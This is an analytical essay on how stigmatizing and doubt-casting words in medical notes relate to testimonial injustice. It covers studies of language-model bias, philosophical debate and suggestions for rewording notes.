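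### Reasoning and rewriting

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or minimized it where they couldn't turn it off. Because a hospital might well use a model with reasoning on, they ran a second test in which the most affected model for each condition reasoned at a high or maximum setting. Reasoning reduced the drop in treatment scores but didn't eliminate it, and it helped much less when the note contained many stigmatizing passages. For Gemini on the cirrhosis case, the benefit almost vanished.

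Huang and colleagues also had each of these models rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. They defined doubt, blame and maligning in the instructions, and told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than reasoning, and neither improved the attitude scores much. They conclude that models have difficulty recognizing stigmatizing language even while it influences them.

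The instructions may be part of the reason. A model that isn't allowed to add anything can change "claims to have remained abstinent" to "reports that he has remained abstinent", but it can't restore the neutral note's plain statement that he has, because it can't verify that. A human editor would face the same limit, because rewording a note can't recover what the first clinician failed to find out.

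### Newer models and real records

The developers have since released newer versions of several of the nine models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on these newer models, or one that uses real notes. The closest later work examined the language that models themselves produce.

According to Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), Yang and colleagues ran 107 models on 35 tasks using real clinical data. They found stigmatizing terms in the models' written reasoning in 84 percent of the 3,745 combinations of model and task. In about 20 percent of the combinations, the model amplified the bias in the original notes. The rate of stigmatizing terms was 2.35 percent for models designed to reason and 1.70 percent for the others. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect of a note's wording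 on treatment, but it also gives a model more chances to write stigmatizing terms itself.

Models that used more stigmatizing terms also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.304. Yesil Science attributes the lower accuracy to the bias, but weaker models may do worse on both measures. The search covered stigmatizing terms in general, so it doesn't show how often the models' wording cast doubt on a patient's account.

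Better instructions cut the rate of such terms by up to 92 percent without making the models worse at the tasks. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports a similar improvement from a test of 14 models on questions about alcohol and drug use. Physicians found stigmatizing language in 35.4 percent of answers given without tailored instructions and 6.3 percent of answers given with them. Making a model avoid stigmatizing words appears to be much easier than making it disregard a doctor's doubts about a patient.

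An op-ed on Doximity, a professional network for doctors, mentions a study of 60,000 intensive care admissions in which a model trained on notes with stigmatizing language predicted deaths less accurately. Death is a better measure than the 0-to-100 scale in one respect, since nobody has to decide which treatment plan was best. But predicting who will die is very different from deciding whether to believe a patient who reports pain, and a less accurate model could overestimate or underestimate the risk of death.

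## Does the pattern amount to testimonial injustice?

Prejudice almost certainly explains some of the extra doubt in notes about Black patients, so some of that doubt is testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Nobody can yet say how much of it is, or show that a particular note is an example. The argument is strongest for phrases such as "poor historian", where the racial gap remained after adjustment for other differences, and weakest for "reports" and "denies". Some philosophers have proposed broader definitions that would cover parts of the pattern Fricker's leaves out.

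### One note, tested

By Fricker's definition, a speaker suffers the central kind of testimonial injustice if and only if the speaker gets a credibility deficit "owing to identity prejudice in the hearer". Beach and colleagues give "patient *insists* the pain is still a 10" as an example of language that suggests insincerity. If an emergency doctor writes this about a Black man, whether he has suffered testimonial injustice depends on facts about the doctor that aren't in the sentence.

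For this to be testimonial injustice, the doctor must have believed the man less than the evidence warranted. "Insists" implies that someone challenged him, but that could have been the triage nurse, and the doctor may have written the word while ordering more pain relief. A doctor who did doubt him may have had good grounds, for example if the man had told the nurse ten minutes earlier that the pain was down to a 4. Fricker asks hearers to match their belief to the evidence, so if all the evidence supported the man's account and the doctor discounted it anyway, he received a credibility deficit even if he was exaggerating.

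A credibility deficit can be too small to change the treatment. Fricker expects prejudice to lower a speaker's credibility by degrees more often than it makes a hearer reject a plainly believable statement. Suppose the doctor gives another dose whenever they think there is at least a 70 percent chance that the pain is severe, and the evidence supports an estimate of 85 percent. If prejudice lowers the doctor's estimate to 75 percent, the man still gets the dose. If it lowers the estimate to 65 percent, he doesn't. On Fricker's account, the doctor has wronged him as a knower in both cases, but prejudice would change his drug chart only in the second.

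Prejudice must also have caused the credibility deficit. One test is whether the same doctor, with the same evidence, would have believed a White man who said the same thing. A doctor who would have believed him might still not be prejudiced in Fricker's sense. A trainee whose teachers said that Black patients overstate their pain, and who has met no evidence against it, is like Fricker's Solomon, a boy who had never met a woman with a university education. But a trainee in a busy emergency department is unlikely to go long without meeting evidence against the belief. One who keeps it after treating many Black patients whose scans and blood tests support their accounts is prejudiced.

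The doctor could also be prejudiced about something other than race, such as opioid use or frequent visits. Fricker discusses an international conference where scientists looked down on philosophers of science as out of touch and so gave them less credibility. She classes this injustice as incidental because the prejudice didn't affect other parts of the philosophers' lives. A dislike of frequent visitors may likewise be limited to the hospital. Prejudice against drug users also affects them in court, at work and in housing, so it is much closer to what she calls systematic injustice.

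The doubt in the note must also be the doctor's own. If a resident copied "insists" from the triage note, or an AI scribe chose the word, the doctor who signed may have believed the patient completely.

### From one note to thirteen million

A word in a note shows what a clinician wrote, not what the clinician believed, but word counts across many notes may still be evidence of injustice. Beach and colleagues argue that the racial difference in how often clinicians use these words suggests implicit bias overall. They say that they cannot show, and do not mean to assert, that any individual clinician who uses one of the words is biased against any individual patient.

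Medical researchers often make this kind of argument. They can establish that smoking caused many of the lung cancers in a city without knowing which patients would have fallen ill anyway. Clinicians undermined the patient's credibility in 45,536 notes about Black patients, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.29. By the same arithmetic, if prejudice explained the whole adjusted gap, it would account for roughly 10,000 of those notes, a little under a quarter, though nobody could identify which ones.

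The argument is weaker than the one about smoking because epidemiologists have ruled out most other explanations for the link between smoking and cancer, and researchers have not done the same for credibility language. Beach and colleagues suggest one such explanation themselves. Critics of the phrase "poor historian" have long said that some doctors use it after failing to take a good history, so its more frequent use for Black patients may partly reflect clinicians' poor communication with them.

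Such a failure isn't always testimonial injustice. Fricker excuses the ethicist whose careless web search led her to underrate a colleague, because carelessness alone is not an ethical fault in the required sense. A doctor who takes poor histories from everyone is in a similar position, but a doctor who asks Black patients fewer questions, expecting less useful answers, is acting on prejudice before the patient has said much. The notes alone can't show which doctor is more typical, and this matters a great deal because the gap in competence words was the largest after adjustment.

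Evidence from outside the notes makes prejudice a more likely explanation. Even Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, accept that race and gender biases in diagnosis and treatment are well documented throughout medicine, although they argue against importing the concept of epistemic injustice into psychiatric practice. Biases that affect what clinicians prescribe probably sometimes affect whom they believe too.

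Counting words can also miss injustice. Fricker describes a society in which women never set their word against a man's, so a man can silence a woman without doing anything. Some patients stay silent in a similar way. Kidd and Carel quote a woman whose consultant told her she needed an operation just after a gynecological examination, while she sat in a hospital gown that did not close, worried about leaving a wet patch on the chair. "I said nothing", she wrote. A record of that visit might contain no doubt words, because she said nothing that the consultant could doubt.

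### When doubt is warranted

Doctors should sometimes doubt what a patient says. Kious and colleagues describe a depressed man in an emergency room who denies any recent suicide attempt, but his blood contains a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen and marks around his neck suggest he tried to hang himself. Kious and colleagues would doubt him at first and look for other explanations of the marks, and they worry that advocates of epistemic justice would call this morally wrong.

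These psychiatrists do not commit testimonial injustice under Fricker's definition. The man's blood test and the condition of his neck are evidence against his statement, so a hearer who doubts him is matching belief to evidence. Kious and colleagues present their worry as a suspicion and cite nobody who says that doctors should take such a patient at his word. Their complaint would be stronger against studies that treat every "denies" as an injustice, since a careful psychiatrist might well write that this man "denies" an attempt.

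Kious and colleagues' more important argument separates diagnosis from race and gender. Race doesn't affect how accurately a patient can report pain, so lowering a patient's credibility because of race is always a mistake. Psychiatric illness, however, sometimes does affect what a person can know. They discuss a woman with psychosis whose fear that her partner would leave her seemed delusional to her clinicians but turned out to be right. They lean toward seeing the clinicians' judgment as just a mistake rather than a moral wrong.

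This distinction helps interpret the credibility studies, though not always in the clinicians' favor. Beach and colleagues adjusted for substance use disorder and severe mental illness, which makes sense if those conditions give clinicians legitimate reasons for doubt. But a condition can justify doubt about one subject and not others. Kious and colleagues agree, and say they know of no psychiatrist who would dismiss everything a patient says because the patient is deluded about his ancestry. The phrase "poor historian" does not convey such limits well.

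They also argue that the concept adds little, since ordinary standards of care already require doctors to check records, call relatives and keep an open mind. That is probably right for a single patient, because dismissing a man's pain without reason is already bad practice. But a reviewer who reads notes one at a time could find each use of "poor historian" defensible and never notice that clinicians use the phrase more for Black patients than for White patients with similar insurance and diagnoses. The concept of testimonial injustice directs attention to who gets doubted, which reviewers can see only by comparing groups.

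Kious and colleagues object that critics of psychiatry generalize from a handful of cases without evidence that the cases are typical. The large counts of credibility language are an attempt to supply such evidence for other fields. Beach and colleagues did not include psychiatry, so their counts don't resolve the objection for that field.

Other philosophers have defended the concept's use in psychiatry. In *Psychiatrists Can Also Experience Epistemic Injustice*, Daly and Buedo (2024) endorse a reply to Kious and colleagues in which Ian James Kidd, Lucienne Spencer and Eleanor Harris warn against overlooking the psychiatrist's "unique epistemic power". Psychiatrists can sometimes have patients detained, so a patient they wrongly disbelieve may have much more to lose.

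### Can there be injustice without a prejudiced hearer?

In the 2021 clinic study, most of the gap in evidentials came from which doctors Black patients saw. If those doctors wrote "reports" for everybody out of habit, no hearer was prejudiced, so Fricker's definition does not apply. Even so, Black patients as a group had records in which doctors vouched for less of what they said.

Fricker's account of power leaves room for this kind of case. She contrasts power that somebody exercises, as when a traffic warden issues a fine, with power that is "purely structural". Her example is a social group whose members tend not to vote, for complicated social reasons, though nobody in particular is keeping them from the polls. But she defines testimonial injustice by the hearer's prejudice.

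In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2012) argues that a focus on individual virtue is not enough, and that we must also ask what justice requires of the systems that gather and assess testimony. Concept Cartography's *Structural testimonial injustice* quotes a later definition by the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer, in which the injustice comes from inequalities within institutions that give some people fewer chances to give testimony. Anderson's example is unequal access to education, which leaves some people less able to participate fully as knowers.

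In an abstract for a talk in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* program, Fricker describes a shift from a purely "transactional" conception of testimonial injustice, limited to one speaker and one hearer, to one that also includes Anderson's structural kind. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argues that public institutions such as police forces and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice as much as individuals do.

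The choice between these conceptions affects which statistics matter. Emergency departments and trainees wrote a larger share of Black patients' notes, and anyone looking for prejudiced hearers should adjust for this, as Beach and colleagues did. Anyone looking for structural injustice might regard that larger share as part of the problem, since a patient who gets most of their care in a crowded emergency department has less chance to give a full account. On that view, adjusting for department and type of clinician removes some of the injustice the study is trying to measure, and the true odds ratio lies somewhere between the adjusted 1.29 and the unadjusted 1.55.

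Uneven word counts are still not enough to show structural injustice. On Wanderer's definition, the institution's inequalities must reduce some patients' chances to be heard, and nobody has shown that an extra "reports" does this. Shorter visits, missing interpreters or repeated changes of doctor are more plausible causes, and researchers could study them directly.

### Informants and sources of information

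Fricker thinks testimonial injustice demotes a person from an informant to a mere source of information. An informant tells you something, whereas a source of information is anything you can learn from, including objects. In Fricker's example, a host can infer that it is raining, without being told, when a guest arrives bedraggled and shaking an umbrella. Fricker takes the distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig. As Wanderer explains in *Varieties of testimonial injustice*, Craig imagined a simple community whose members need true beliefs about their surroundings and can either rely on their own senses or find somebody better placed to know.

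Doctors have to treat patients both as informants and as sources of evidence. When a woman says in slurred speech that she feels fine, the slurring is evidence that something is wrong. Fricker doesn't object to using people as sources of evidence, as long as the hearer also treats them as informants.

Constant attribution could have the effect she objects to if doctors come to read "reports 10/10 pain" the way they read a pulse rate, as one more sign to interpret. Anspach's contrast between tests that "show" and patients who "state" gives some reason to worry about this. But "the patient reports" presents the patient as a person who told the doctor something, whereas a doctor who writes only "10/10 pain" states the pain as fact and leaves out the person who described it. So attribution alone does not turn a patient into a mere source of information.

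The idea of demotion also fits badly with the words that express the most doubt. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, recounts an argument by the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus that a thermometer can mislead us but we never call it insincere. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to have taken her insulin is judging her as a person who can tell the truth or lie. Pohlhaus concludes that people who get too little credibility are treated as lesser subjects, whose knowledge counts only within limits that others set, rather than as objects. If she is right, disbelieving a patient can still be wrong, but Fricker has misdescribed why.

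Lobb (2018), in *Prediscursive Epistemic Injury*, describes a doctor who outwardly treats his patient as an informant but becomes dubious as soon as she contradicts his paperwork. The example suggests that a doctor's response to being contradicted is a more telling sign than any single verb. A doctor who takes patients seriously could still fill a note with "reports", and one who never corrects the record when a patient says it is wrong could write a note with no evidentials.

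### "Good historian" and too much credibility

Clinicians praised Asian patients as "good historians" more often than they praised White patients, which raises the question of whether too much credibility can also be an injustice. Fricker holds that it does not normally wrong the person who receives it. She also thinks that credibility, unlike money, is not limited, so believing one person more does not require believing another less.

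Other philosophers disagree. *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice* summarizes José Medina's 2011 argument that judgments of credibility are always comparative, so that an excess for some people goes with a deficit for others. It also reports that David Coady finds it "clearly wrong" to say that credibility is not finite.

Medina's view is convincing when two accounts conflict. Robinson's jurors could not believe both him and his accuser. When a patient says that nobody gave him his evening dose and the nurse says that she did, a doctor who trusts the nurse more has to trust the patient less. But most histories have no conflicting account, and a doctor can call an Asian patient a "good historian" without trusting a Black patient any less. Clinicians did use the phrase less often for Black patients, but the separate gap in their use of "poor historian" is better evidence of a deficit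 than any praise they gave to others.

Davis argues that giving someone too much credibility can wrong that person. In one of Davis's examples, a man in a store asks a woman where to find the dryer sheets. When she answers that she doesn't work there, he replies, "I know you don't work here, but you're a woman!" In another, high school students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian American student for help because they have heard that Asian Americans are good at math. Davis thinks the woman and the Asian American student both suffer an injustice, because the people asking treat them as interchangeable with anyone else of the same gender or race.

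Whether this applies to "good historian" depends on why clinicians wrote it. If they assumed that Asian patients are careful and precise, the phrase fits Davis's account. That assumption could also do practical harm, because a doctor who trusts it might not double-check the drug list of an Asian patient who is confused about it. But if clinicians remarked on a clear history because they had expected a poor one, as Beach and colleagues suspect, they gave the patient too little credibility at first and then about the right amount.

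A doctor who records surprise that a patient was clear might commit an injustice even if the doctor gives the patient due credibility. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer can commit testimonial injustice while giving the speaker exactly the credibility the speaker merits. Such a note is faintly insulting, but it is a much smaller matter than disbelieving a patient's pain.

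The lower rate of words such as "claims" in notes about Asian and Hispanic patients may not reflect greater trust either. Beach and colleagues suggest that clinicians have more superficial conversations with patients they see as foreign, and so have fewer occasions to suspect them of insincerity. If so, the absence of these words could mean that clinicians asked few questions.

### The doctor who reads the note next

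The worst effects of a doubtful note may come from a reader who has no prejudice. In *Medical Records and Epistemic Injustice*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Anna Nelson imagines a woman with years of severe menstrual pain. Tests find small ovarian cysts. Her doctor says further investigation would require exploratory surgery and strongly advises against it. She takes his advice, but he writes that she "declined" further investigation. The next doctor reads this and wonders whether she would have refused if her pain were as bad as she says.

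Nelson, who researches ethical and legal issues in women's health care, calls inaccurate notes like this one a "vehicle" for doubt about what the patient says later, but she does not regard the note as an epistemic injustice in itself. This seems right about the first doctor, who may have believed everything the woman told him and chosen "declined" because it was quick to type.

The next doctor's conduct is harder to judge. She has evidence from the chart that the patient turned down treatment, and she gives the patient's word less weight to match, which looks like an innocent mistake by Fricker's standard. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that Fricker's rule of matching belief to the evidence cannot rule out every kind of testimonial injustice. The case of a doctor who faithfully follows a misleading chart is a good reason to take that argument seriously.

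The next doctor may still be at fault. "Declined" doesn't indicate how much pain the woman was in, because people refuse surgery for many reasons, including fear, cost and small children at home. A doctor who infers from "declined" that the pain was not that bad may be relying on a stereotype that women exaggerate pain. If she would have asked a man why he declined, she has committed an injustice of her own, which the earlier note only made possible.

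Doubt passed from one doctor to the next also weakens a safeguard that Kious and colleagues describe, which is that psychiatrists keep checking a patient's claims after the first meeting. If a new patient claims to be Elon Musk's adult son, they will probably doubt him, but they will also interview him again, call his relatives, read his records and contact his previous doctors. Each check can correct a mistake only if it does not repeat it. Calling a relative provides new evidence, but reading a chart in which an earlier doctor wrote "unreliable" may only repeat that doctor's opinion.

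### Women's records

Nelson's argument helps explain how notes could harm women even though the counts showed little difference in doubt words between men's and women's notes. Women with gynecological conditions often see several doctors before getting a diagnosis. Nelson cites British research that found patients see around three doctors before being diagnosed with polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder. Each new doctor knows the patient mainly through her record, so a careless phrase has more chances to do damage than it would in the notes of a patient who has seen the same doctor for years.

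Nelson also thinks the lack of research on conditions such as endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows outside it, makes women's accounts seem less credible. A doctor who has learned little about a disease has less reason to find its symptoms plausible. This problem is structural and would remain even if no doctor were prejudiced against women.

The argument is plausible, but Nelson supports it with an invented case rather than a study of records. The words involved also fall outside the usual lists of credibility language, since "declined" is neither an evidential nor a judgment word. To test the argument, researchers would need to find notes that misstate a woman's decision and compare how the next doctors treated her with how they treated women whose notes were accurate.

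### Is the concept being stretched?

Philosophers have proposed dropping each part of Fricker's definition. Davis and Luzzi argue that testimonial injustice does not require a credibility deficit, and Anderson's structural account does not require a prejudiced hearer. There are serious reasons for each change, but if researchers accepted them all, almost any unfairness in how people speak and listen would count as testimonial injustice, and the term would mean very little.

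Fricker reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where there is something ethically bad about the hearer's judgment. She concedes that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice. That broader use is more harmful in medicine than in philosophy, because a doctor who hears that her notes contain testimonial injustice will reasonably think she is being called prejudiced, whatever definition the researchers had in mind.

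In their discussion section, Beach and colleagues say that clinicians were more likely to insinuate that Black patients were not truthful or not competent, and they call this testimonial injustice outright. A few paragraphs later, they say that the differences "suggest" implicit bias and that they accuse no individual clinician. Their data support the second statement but not the first. Andrews and colleagues have even less basis for the label because they also count words like "reports".

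Researchers could avoid much of the dispute by saying which kind of injustice they mean. "Poor historian" and "claims" are reasonable evidence for Fricker's original kind, because clinicians who use them usually doubt the patient. More frequent use of "reports" in one group's notes is at most a reason to look for the structural kind, because a doctor may write "reports" only to record that the information came from the patient.

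## What could clinicians write instead?

A clinician who believes a patient has a headache can write "has a headache". If part of the history is uncertain, the clinician can name that part instead of calling the patient a poor historian. A clinician who doubts the patient's account can record the conflicting facts and give the reason for the doubt. These changes lose very little medical information if the clinician makes them carefully, but they take longer than writing "claims". Courses have made medical students feel more prepared to write this way, but there is little evidence yet that their notes improved.

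### When to write "has" and when to write "reports"

Only the patient can know whether she has a headache, so writing "patient reports" before it adds almost nothing for the next doctor. Attribution is more useful for things somebody could check, such as when she took a drug or whether another doctor diagnosed heart disease.

The replacements that Lee and colleagues suggest don't distinguish between a symptom and its timing. They would change "reports numbness for 10 hours" to "had numbness for 10 hours". The numbness needs no attribution, but the ten hours could matter a lot if the patient is having a stroke, because doctors usually give clot-dissolving drugs only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. "Numb since about 7 a.m.; her husband saw her dropping things at 8" presents the symptom as fact and shows how certain the time is.

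Lee and colleagues would also change "claims she took her insulin" to "took her insulin", but the doctor usually can't know that she did. "Says she took 20 units at 8 a.m." removes the insinuation and still shows that the information came from the patient.

Patients and doctors preferred this kind of neutral attribution in four focus groups described in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). The 27 participants were patients who read their notes, doctors used to having patients read them, medical educators and residents. All four groups gave examples of words to avoid, including "complains", "denies", "claims" and "endorses". They recommended "says" and "reports" instead. But both words are on Lee's list of doubt language, so a hospital that trained its doctors to follow this advice and then measured the result with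 Lee's list could wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

One of the groups' suggestions, replacing "denies" with "does not report", is worse than the original wording because a patient may not report chest pain if nobody asked about it. "No chest pain when asked" doesn't sound like an accusation and makes clear that somebody asked.

### Naming the gap and the reason for doubt

The focus groups also advised against the label "poor historian". A specific description is more useful because it helps the next reader decide what to do. A doctor who reads "doesn't know the names of two of her drugs" can call the pharmacy, and one who reads "hearing aid broken, history from daughter" can find a way to talk to the patient directly. If a patient seems confused, the clinician can record what the patient got wrong, such as the month or the name of the hospital.

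Participants also recommended leaving out "pleasant", because readers might infer that patients not described that way are unpleasant. The same reasoning applies to "good historian". A doctor can instead write that a patient "brought a list of her drugs and gave exact dates", which supports the patient's account without judging her.

When a clinician has grounds for doubt, the best advice is still Isaac and Enos's, which is to write down the reason for any conflict between what the patient says and what the clinician sees. Physicians in the focus groups suggested using "I" in the part of the note that gives their opinion. For example, "I'm not sure he has been taking the tablets, because the pharmacy last filled the prescription in March" shows whose judgment this is and what would change it.

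The conflicting fact has to be real evidence, though. Beach and colleagues quote a note about a patient who "reports adherence to meds but doesn't know Lasix dosing". The doctor gave a reason for doubt, but a weak one, because plenty of people take a pill every morning without knowing how many milligrams it contains.

Sympathetic descriptions of a person's feelings can also go beyond the evidence. Mathew Pauley, an ethicist at a California hospital system, told Kusterbeck that instead of "Surrogate is argumentative" (a surrogate makes decisions for a patient who can't), an ethicist could write that the surrogate seems afraid of her husband dying and feels disrespected. The suggested wording is much kinder, and it opens with "I believe", which marks it as an opinion. But it is still a guess about her state of mind, and neither version records what she asked for.

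### A note rewritten line by line

This invented note about a patient in an emergency department contains most of the wording that researchers have objected to:

> 54-year-old woman, poor historian, complains of back pain. Claims it is "10/10". Apparently fell at work. Denies numbness or trouble passing urine. Insists Tylenol doesn't help. States she takes her blood pressure tablets. Adamant that she has not been drinking. Asking for oxycodone by name, ?drug-seeking.

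The rewritten version assumes that the doctor remembers the visit and can add facts that the original left out.

| Original | Rewritten | Was clinical information lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor historian | Unsure whether the pain began on Monday or Tuesday; clear on everything else | No. Only the date is in doubt. |
| Complains of back pain | Has lower back pain | No. |
| Claims it is "10/10" | Pain 10/10 now; 6/10 at triage an hour ago | No. The original hid the earlier score. The change could mean that she is exaggerating or that she is getting worse. |
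| Apparently fell at work | Her husband says she slipped at work on Monday; she has not mentioned a fall | No. The next doctor now knows who said it and can ask her about it in private. |
| Denies numbness or trouble passing urine | No numbness or trouble passing urine when asked | No. These symptoms can signal an emergency in the spine, so it matters that somebody asked. |
| Insists Tylenol doesn't help | Took 1 g of Tylenol at 8 a.m. without relief | A little. Nobody saw her take it, and the time of the next safe dose depends on the time of this one. |
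| States she takes her blood pressure tablets | Says she takes lisinopril daily; blood pressure 178/102; refill dates not yet checked | No. The attribution stays because the high reading could mean missed tablets or too low a dose. |
| Adamant that she has not been drinking | Says she has not drunk alcohol today; breath smells of alcohol; blood test sent | No. The reason for doubt is now visible, and the test can settle it. |
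| Asking for oxycodone by name, ?drug-seeking | Asks for oxycodone, which worked after surgery in 2023; state database shows no opioid prescriptions since | Only the doctor's suspicion, which the database does not support. If it had shown three prescribers this month, the note should include that. |

The rewritten note is more than twice as long, mostly because it adds facts. The main practical drawback of the advice is that somebody has to collect those facts by asking another question or searching a database.

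### Teaching programs

The focus groups' recommendations became a checklist for first-year students at Harvard Medical School. *A Patient-Centered Documentation Skills Curriculum for Preclerkship Medical Students* (Eng, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) describes the course, which 173 medical and dental students took. It began with a 45-minute online module and a two-hour workshop where students criticized and rewrote a sample note. Over the following months, each student wrote 25 notes about real patients, and teachers graded up to 15 of them against the checklist.

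First-year students rated how prepared they felt to write a patient-centered note at 2.2 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.9 a few months later. But their rating for writing any clinical note rose almost as much, from 2.3 to 3.8, so much of the gain may come from several months of practice rather than the workshop. Only 91 students answered the later survey, compared with 172 before the workshop.

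Two months after the workshop, 86 percent of students correctly answered an exam question about recognizing biased language, and 93 percent did so at ten months. There was no exam before the workshop to compare these scores with. The most useful evidence would be the notes themselves. Teachers submitted 2,232 graded checklists, but Eng and colleagues had not yet analyzed them when they published.

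Some students said that senior doctors and residents did not write the way the course taught. This could undo much of the training, since students learn words like "denies" by copying their seniors. *Beyond Words* proposes returning to the subject once students start on hospital wards, so that they can discuss this conflict openly. Similar teaching has started elsewhere, including a session for first-year students described in *When Words Shape Care*.

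The checklist also has gaps. Vanka and colleagues ran out of time after four groups, before they could tell whether more groups would raise new points. They acknowledge that patients with low incomes, limited education or poor English use online records less, so the guidelines may not reflect their experience. Some of these patients may be among those clinicians doubt most.

Letting patients read their notes may change how clinicians write, even without any training. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* compares 876 notes on 97 patients from before and after a mental health service opened its records. Raters scored 16 features of the language from 1 (not present) to 3 (present), and 11 changed significantly. The average score for being easy to understand rose from 2.47 to 2.73. "Monoglossic" language, which presents a single viewpoint as fact, fell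 from 2.74 to 2.57, and "heteroglossic" language, which acknowledges other voices, rose from 1.13 to 1.34.

Linguists usually count attribution as heteroglossic, meaning that it acknowledges more than one viewpoint, so these clinicians may have written phrases like "the patient reports" slightly more often once patients could read the notes. Lee and colleagues recommend the opposite, but the change might still have made the notes fairer to patients. A before-and-after comparison can't show that opening the records caused the changes.

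### Flags and templates

While a clinician types, software could flag words that cast doubt on what the patient reports. Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues have published a plan for a system called ENGAGE that would identify and replace stigmatizing language in notes, but the plan contains no results.

Whether flags would help depends on the word. A flag on "claims" would usually be right, but a flag on "reports" would appear so often that clinicians would soon ignore it. Chen and colleagues also warn that a detector whose error rates differ between groups would correct some patients' notes more than others'.

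Software that prompts doctors to give their reason for doubt or delete the doubting word would be slower but safer than software that replaces the word automatically. Changing "claims he took his tablets" to "reports he took his tablets" removes the insinuation, but also the only sign that the doctor had a concern.

Hospitals can also edit the standard text that clinicians insert into notes. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* covers 93,107 notes from the largest US city-run health system for patients with little money or insurance. The health system's staff are now changing terms such as "substance abuse" to "substance misuse" in note templates and screening forms. This approach doesn't rely on each clinician's memory or goodwill. It could also replace "denies" in templates, but not words that doctors type themselves, such as "insists".

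### Dropping "credibility" from disability claims

The US Social Security Administration has already tried removing a word that casts doubt on people who describe symptoms. Its 1996 ruling *SSR 96-7p* required officials deciding disability claims to make a finding about the credibility of an applicant's statements about pain and other symptoms. In 2016, *SSR 16-3p* replaced that ruling and dropped the term "credibility" to make clear that evaluating symptoms "is not an examination of an individual's character".

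Under the new ruling, officials must ask whether an applicant's statements are consistent with the rest of the evidence. They may not disregard reported pain solely because test results don't support it. If the applicant sought little treatment, they must consider possible reasons, such as cost or side effects. They must also give specific reasons for how they weigh the symptoms, so that the applicant and any reviewer can follow the decision. However, the ruling still refers throughout to "alleged" symptoms, a term that Isaac and Enos advised doctors to avoid.

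Four months later, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner (2016) wrote for the court in *Cole v. Colvin* that the change would not stop the administrative law judges who hear these claims from judging applicants' credibility. He said they would "obviously" go on assessing the credibility of what applicants said about pain, because medical evidence often can't settle the matter.

The case concerned Mikeal Cole, a former welder and factory foreman who had severe arm pain after two accidents. The administrative law judge gave one doctor's opinion no weight because the doctor had based it on Cole's own account. "But what did she expect?" Posner asked, noting that the doctor had also found swelling and a weak grip on examination. Another doctor had recorded Cole's complaints beside nearly normal test results without trying to explain the difference, and the administrative law judge used that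 report against Cole. A sentence explaining the difference might have made the report harder to misuse. The appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider the claim.

The Social Security Administration's records of why federal courts send claims back show no sign that its officials became better at explaining their decisions. According to the agency's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the Court on Remands to SSA*, inadequate reasoning about credibility made up 9.8 percent of all the reasons cited in fiscal year 2015. The agency then renamed the category "symptom evaluation", and its share was between 10.1 and 10.9 percent in each of the next five years.

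Courts judge a decision by the rules in force when the agency made it, so many of the early cases would have fallen under the old ruling. But the Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC*, which covers reviews by the agency's own Appeals Council, also lists inadequate reasoning about symptoms every year from 2020 to 2024, after several years off the list. These figures count faulty explanations, and a stricter rule gives reviewers more faults to find. They can't show whether officials believed more applicants or granted more benefits.

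### What a change of wording can cost

*Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes*, a 2025 study, concedes that eliminating stigmatizing language may not remove the underlying bias, but argues that it is still an essential step. That is reasonable for later readers, who can't pick up doubt that isn't in the note, but the doctor treating the patient may still withhold pain relief. Better wording would also make the bias harder for researchers to detect, and clinicians' lower use of "drug-seeking" for Black patients may already be an example.

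Clinicians who worry about their wording may also leave things out. Eng and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians said they had become less candid since patients gained access to their notes, and about a quarter had changed how they wrote the list of possible diagnoses. The ethicist Olivia Schuman told Kusterbeck that if patients could see every exchange between clinicians, clinicians would censor themselves, which would be worse for patients. She gave the example of a team that suspects a relative of keeping a patient alive to collect the patient's Social Security checks. An ethicist might prefer to pass the suspicion on by phone. It could then spread among colleagues while the family had no way to see or answer it, and a doctor who joined the case later might never hear about it, even if it was true.

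Leaving justified doubt out of a note can kill a patient. Suppose a man in the hospital says he takes 80 milligrams of methadone a day for opioid addiction. If he has missed a week, his tolerance will have dropped, and the full dose could stop his breathing. If a doctor shows trust in him by writing "takes methadone 80 mg daily", a colleague could order that dose. "Claims to take methadone 80 mg daily" might prevent the overdose, but the colleague might then give him nothing and leave him in withdrawal. "Says he takes methadone 80 mg daily; clinic not yet called" shows the colleague what to check before choosing a dose, without suggesting that he is lying.
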